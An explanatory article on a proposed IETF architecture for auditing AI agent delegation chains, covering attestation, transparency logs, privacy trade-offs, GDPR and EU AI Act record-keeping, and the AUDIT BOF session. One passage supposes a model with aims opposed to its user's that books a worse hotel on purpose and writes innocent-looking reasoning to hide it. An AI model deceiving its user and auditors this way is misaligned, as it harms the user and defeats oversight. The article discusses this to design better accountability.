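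Attestation provides evidence of where a record came from. In its weakest form, an agent signs its own record, which shows only that the holder of a certain key made it. In the stronger form, called remote attestation, the computer's hardware produces signed evidence of which software is running and how it is configured. A separate verifier compares this evidence with known good values, and its result accompanies the record. An auditor could then tell whether del-1 came from the approved version of the travel program or a modified one.

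| | Attestation | Transparency log |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | What software made the record, and in what configuration | That the record existed by a certain time and nobody has changed it since |
| A fraud it can expose | A modified program produces a convincing record | A company rewrites a record after a dispute begins |
| What it can't show | That the record is true | That the record is true |

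Suppose Maya types "not that one" and the program misreads it as approval. The software is approved and the hardware is genuine, so the attestation is valid, but the log permanently records that she agreed. A correct program would also record the wrong time if its clock ran ten minutes slow.

Neither method shows that the set of records is complete. If the program never registers the handover at 09:40, the log shows no gap. Numbering each company's records in order would help, since an auditor who found records 56 and 58 would ask for 57, but it wouldn't catch an event that the company never numbered. The best check is to compare different parties' records. The hotel's record names a sub-agent, so if no delegation record explains how the sub-agent became involved, the auditor knows that a record is missing.

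When an agent can't supply evidence about its own software, the draft allows an entry recording that the evidence is absent. This is sensible because many agents run on ordinary laptops without suitable hardware, and an auditor should be able to distinguish those agents from ones whose evidence somebody removed.

### What the architecture can't fix

Kühlewind and Birkholz don't assume that the agent is honest, and they only partly trust the store of records. For anyone worried about a corrupt log, they recommend registering records in several logs and checking that the logs agree. They also name three problems the architecture doesn't solve.

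A service may refuse to record what happened. If the hotel keeps no record, Maya still has the sub-agent's record of sending the order and perhaps a bank's record of the payment. These may show that a booking took place, but not what the hotel checked before accepting it. Large platforms could make record-keeping a condition of doing business with them, though the draft gives nobody the power to require it.

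Another risk is that the operators of all the roles collude, which doesn't require a conspiracy. If a single technology company supplied Maya's assistant, ran the authorization server and operated both the auditing service and the log, all the records would match because the same company wrote them. The draft's separation of roles protects her only if at least one party is independent and willing to contradict the others.

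The third is a model whose own aims conflict with its user's. Records of an agent's actions can show that it booked a worse hotel than it could have, but not whether this was a mistake or deliberate. The draft allows records to include a model's written reasoning where the model exposes it. The model also writes that reasoning, so a deceptive model could give an innocent explanation, and the log would record it accurately without revealing the deception.

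The architecture also works only after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz exclude using these records to stop an action in progress, so even a perfect set of records would not have stopped the order at 10:12. It would not prove that all work under Maya's permission had ended either, because a queued order creates no action record until it reaches the hotel.

### What the records reveal about Maya

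An audit trail complete enough to settle a dispute contains a lot of private information, including Maya's conversation with the travel program. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, since somebody has to pay when one exceeds a budget. But collecting this evidence means recording every booking, and most never lead to a dispute.

The links between records also reveal information. If every service sees the same trace identifier, the services can match their records, as they can with a shared agent identifier. The list of earlier participants shows each service who else was involved, and the parent identifiers show roughly how the job was organized. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that companies already use the equivalent data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts, and attackers use it to study their targets.

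The draft offers several remedies, each with a cost.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Register only a hash of the record and keep the text elsewhere | The contents, from anyone who reads the log | If the text is lost, the hash proves nothing useful |
| Encrypt records or trace identifiers to a chosen auditor | The contents and the links, from the services that handle them | Somebody must choose the auditor in advance, and a stolen key opens everything |
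| Give each service a different identifier | The connection between Maya's hotel and her airline | An auditor needs a table that matches the identifiers |
| Replace the list of participants with an opaque code when a job leaves a company | Who was involved earlier | Only the first company can explain the code |

A hash can reveal a record that is easy to guess. If a record contains only a hotel's name and a price in whole euros up to €600, someone who guesses the hotel can hash all 600 possible records and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to each record before hashing it prevents this. The registration still shows that something happened at a particular time.

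With the opaque code, only the travel company could tell Maya who took part, and she may want to sue that company. The company could instead encrypt the list of participants to an independent auditor when the job starts. The hotel would learn nothing from the encrypted list, and the company couldn't withhold the names later.

A transparency log never deletes anything, which conflicts with limits on how long companies may keep personal information. Storing only hashes in the log reduces the conflict, because a company can delete the original text and leave a hash that readers can't interpret. European data protection law may still treat the hash as personal data if somebody can connect it to Maya.

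Kühlewind and Birkholz leave retention periods to later guidance. The periods should depend on the type of record. A transcript of Maya's conversation reveals a lot about her and is rarely needed once she has returned from her trip without a complaint. The authorization server should keep the record of her withdrawal much longer, because it reveals very little about her and may be the most important record in a dispute.

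### Who may demand the records, and how long they last

The draft refers to "authorized" auditors but gives no one a right to the records. That has to come from law or contract.

Maya is in the best position if European data protection law applies. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about her, normally within a month, or up to three months if the request is complicated. This should cover the travel company's log of her instructions and the authorization server's record of her withdrawal. The regulation doesn't entitle her to information about other people, and the company may leave out the signatures and hashes that would make the copy convincing to anyone else.

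The hotel has no such right to the travel company's records, because data protection rights belong to individuals. A contract with the company could give the hotel a right to inspect them. Otherwise, it would probably have to go to court. American courts routinely order each side to hand over relevant documents, but German courts do so far less often.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. A national authority that gives its reasons can require the provider to hand over its logs.

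The original text of the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies need to check which timetable is in force for their system.

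Booking hotels is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't cover Maya's program under either timetable. The Act is meant to help people monitor a system and identify risks. Even for systems the duties do cover, it doesn't require a log to link a user's approval to each handover or to make later changes detectable. A company could comply fully and still be unable to show who authorized a particular order.

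Six months may also be too short for a private dispute. The ordinary time limit for a contract claim is three years in Germany, counted from the end of a calendar year, and six years in England. A travel company that deleted its logs after six months could destroy the evidence long before Maya lost the right to sue. Keeping everything for six years would be bad for her privacy, so it would be better for the company to give her signed copies of the main records straight away, which she could keep for as long as she liked.

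### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

Companies can adopt parts of this design on their own, but records from a travel program, an authorization server and a hotel can be combined only if all three use the same formats. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore asked the IETF to set up a working group, the kind of committee that writes its standards.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request for a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined the two engineers in proposing it. They expected about 100 people and wanted the session to lead directly to a working group. The only entirely new item listed in the request is a data model for the records. The rest would adapt or extend existing standards, and the request names six IETF groups whose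 technology overlaps with the proposal.

Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who replied to the proposal on a mailing list, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one or more steps use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. This is a serious difficulty because many agents work through a logged-in browser or a fixed key. The draft's HTTP headers could carry a trace identifier through such a step, but without a signature they wouldn't prove who wrote the identifier.

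Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May and revised it twice that month. The IETF changed its status to "declined" on 6 July, according to the request's history, which lists no reason. A plausible reason is the overlap with existing groups, since the IETF might have preferred to give them the work.

The proposal got its session at the next IETF meeting, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The agenda allowed 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the architecture, including how auditing differs from logging. Three other speakers had five minutes each to describe a use. Jonathan Rosenberg, who had co-written one of the two AAuth proposals, would cover individual users, Warren Kumari would cover companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele would cover audio and text conversations. The longest item was half an hour of open discussion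 about what a working group should do, followed by questions to the room.

Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting on 1 December, confirms that the session took place but reports no decision to form a working group. The architecture was still the two engineers' own proposal when they updated it in September. Its field names are placeholders, and some details need work. For example, the text makes the user the subject of every token issued for a job, but the sample token names the agent as its subject. Companies that want to start now can safely adopt the general method of shared identifiers and separately kept records, but should expect to change the format.
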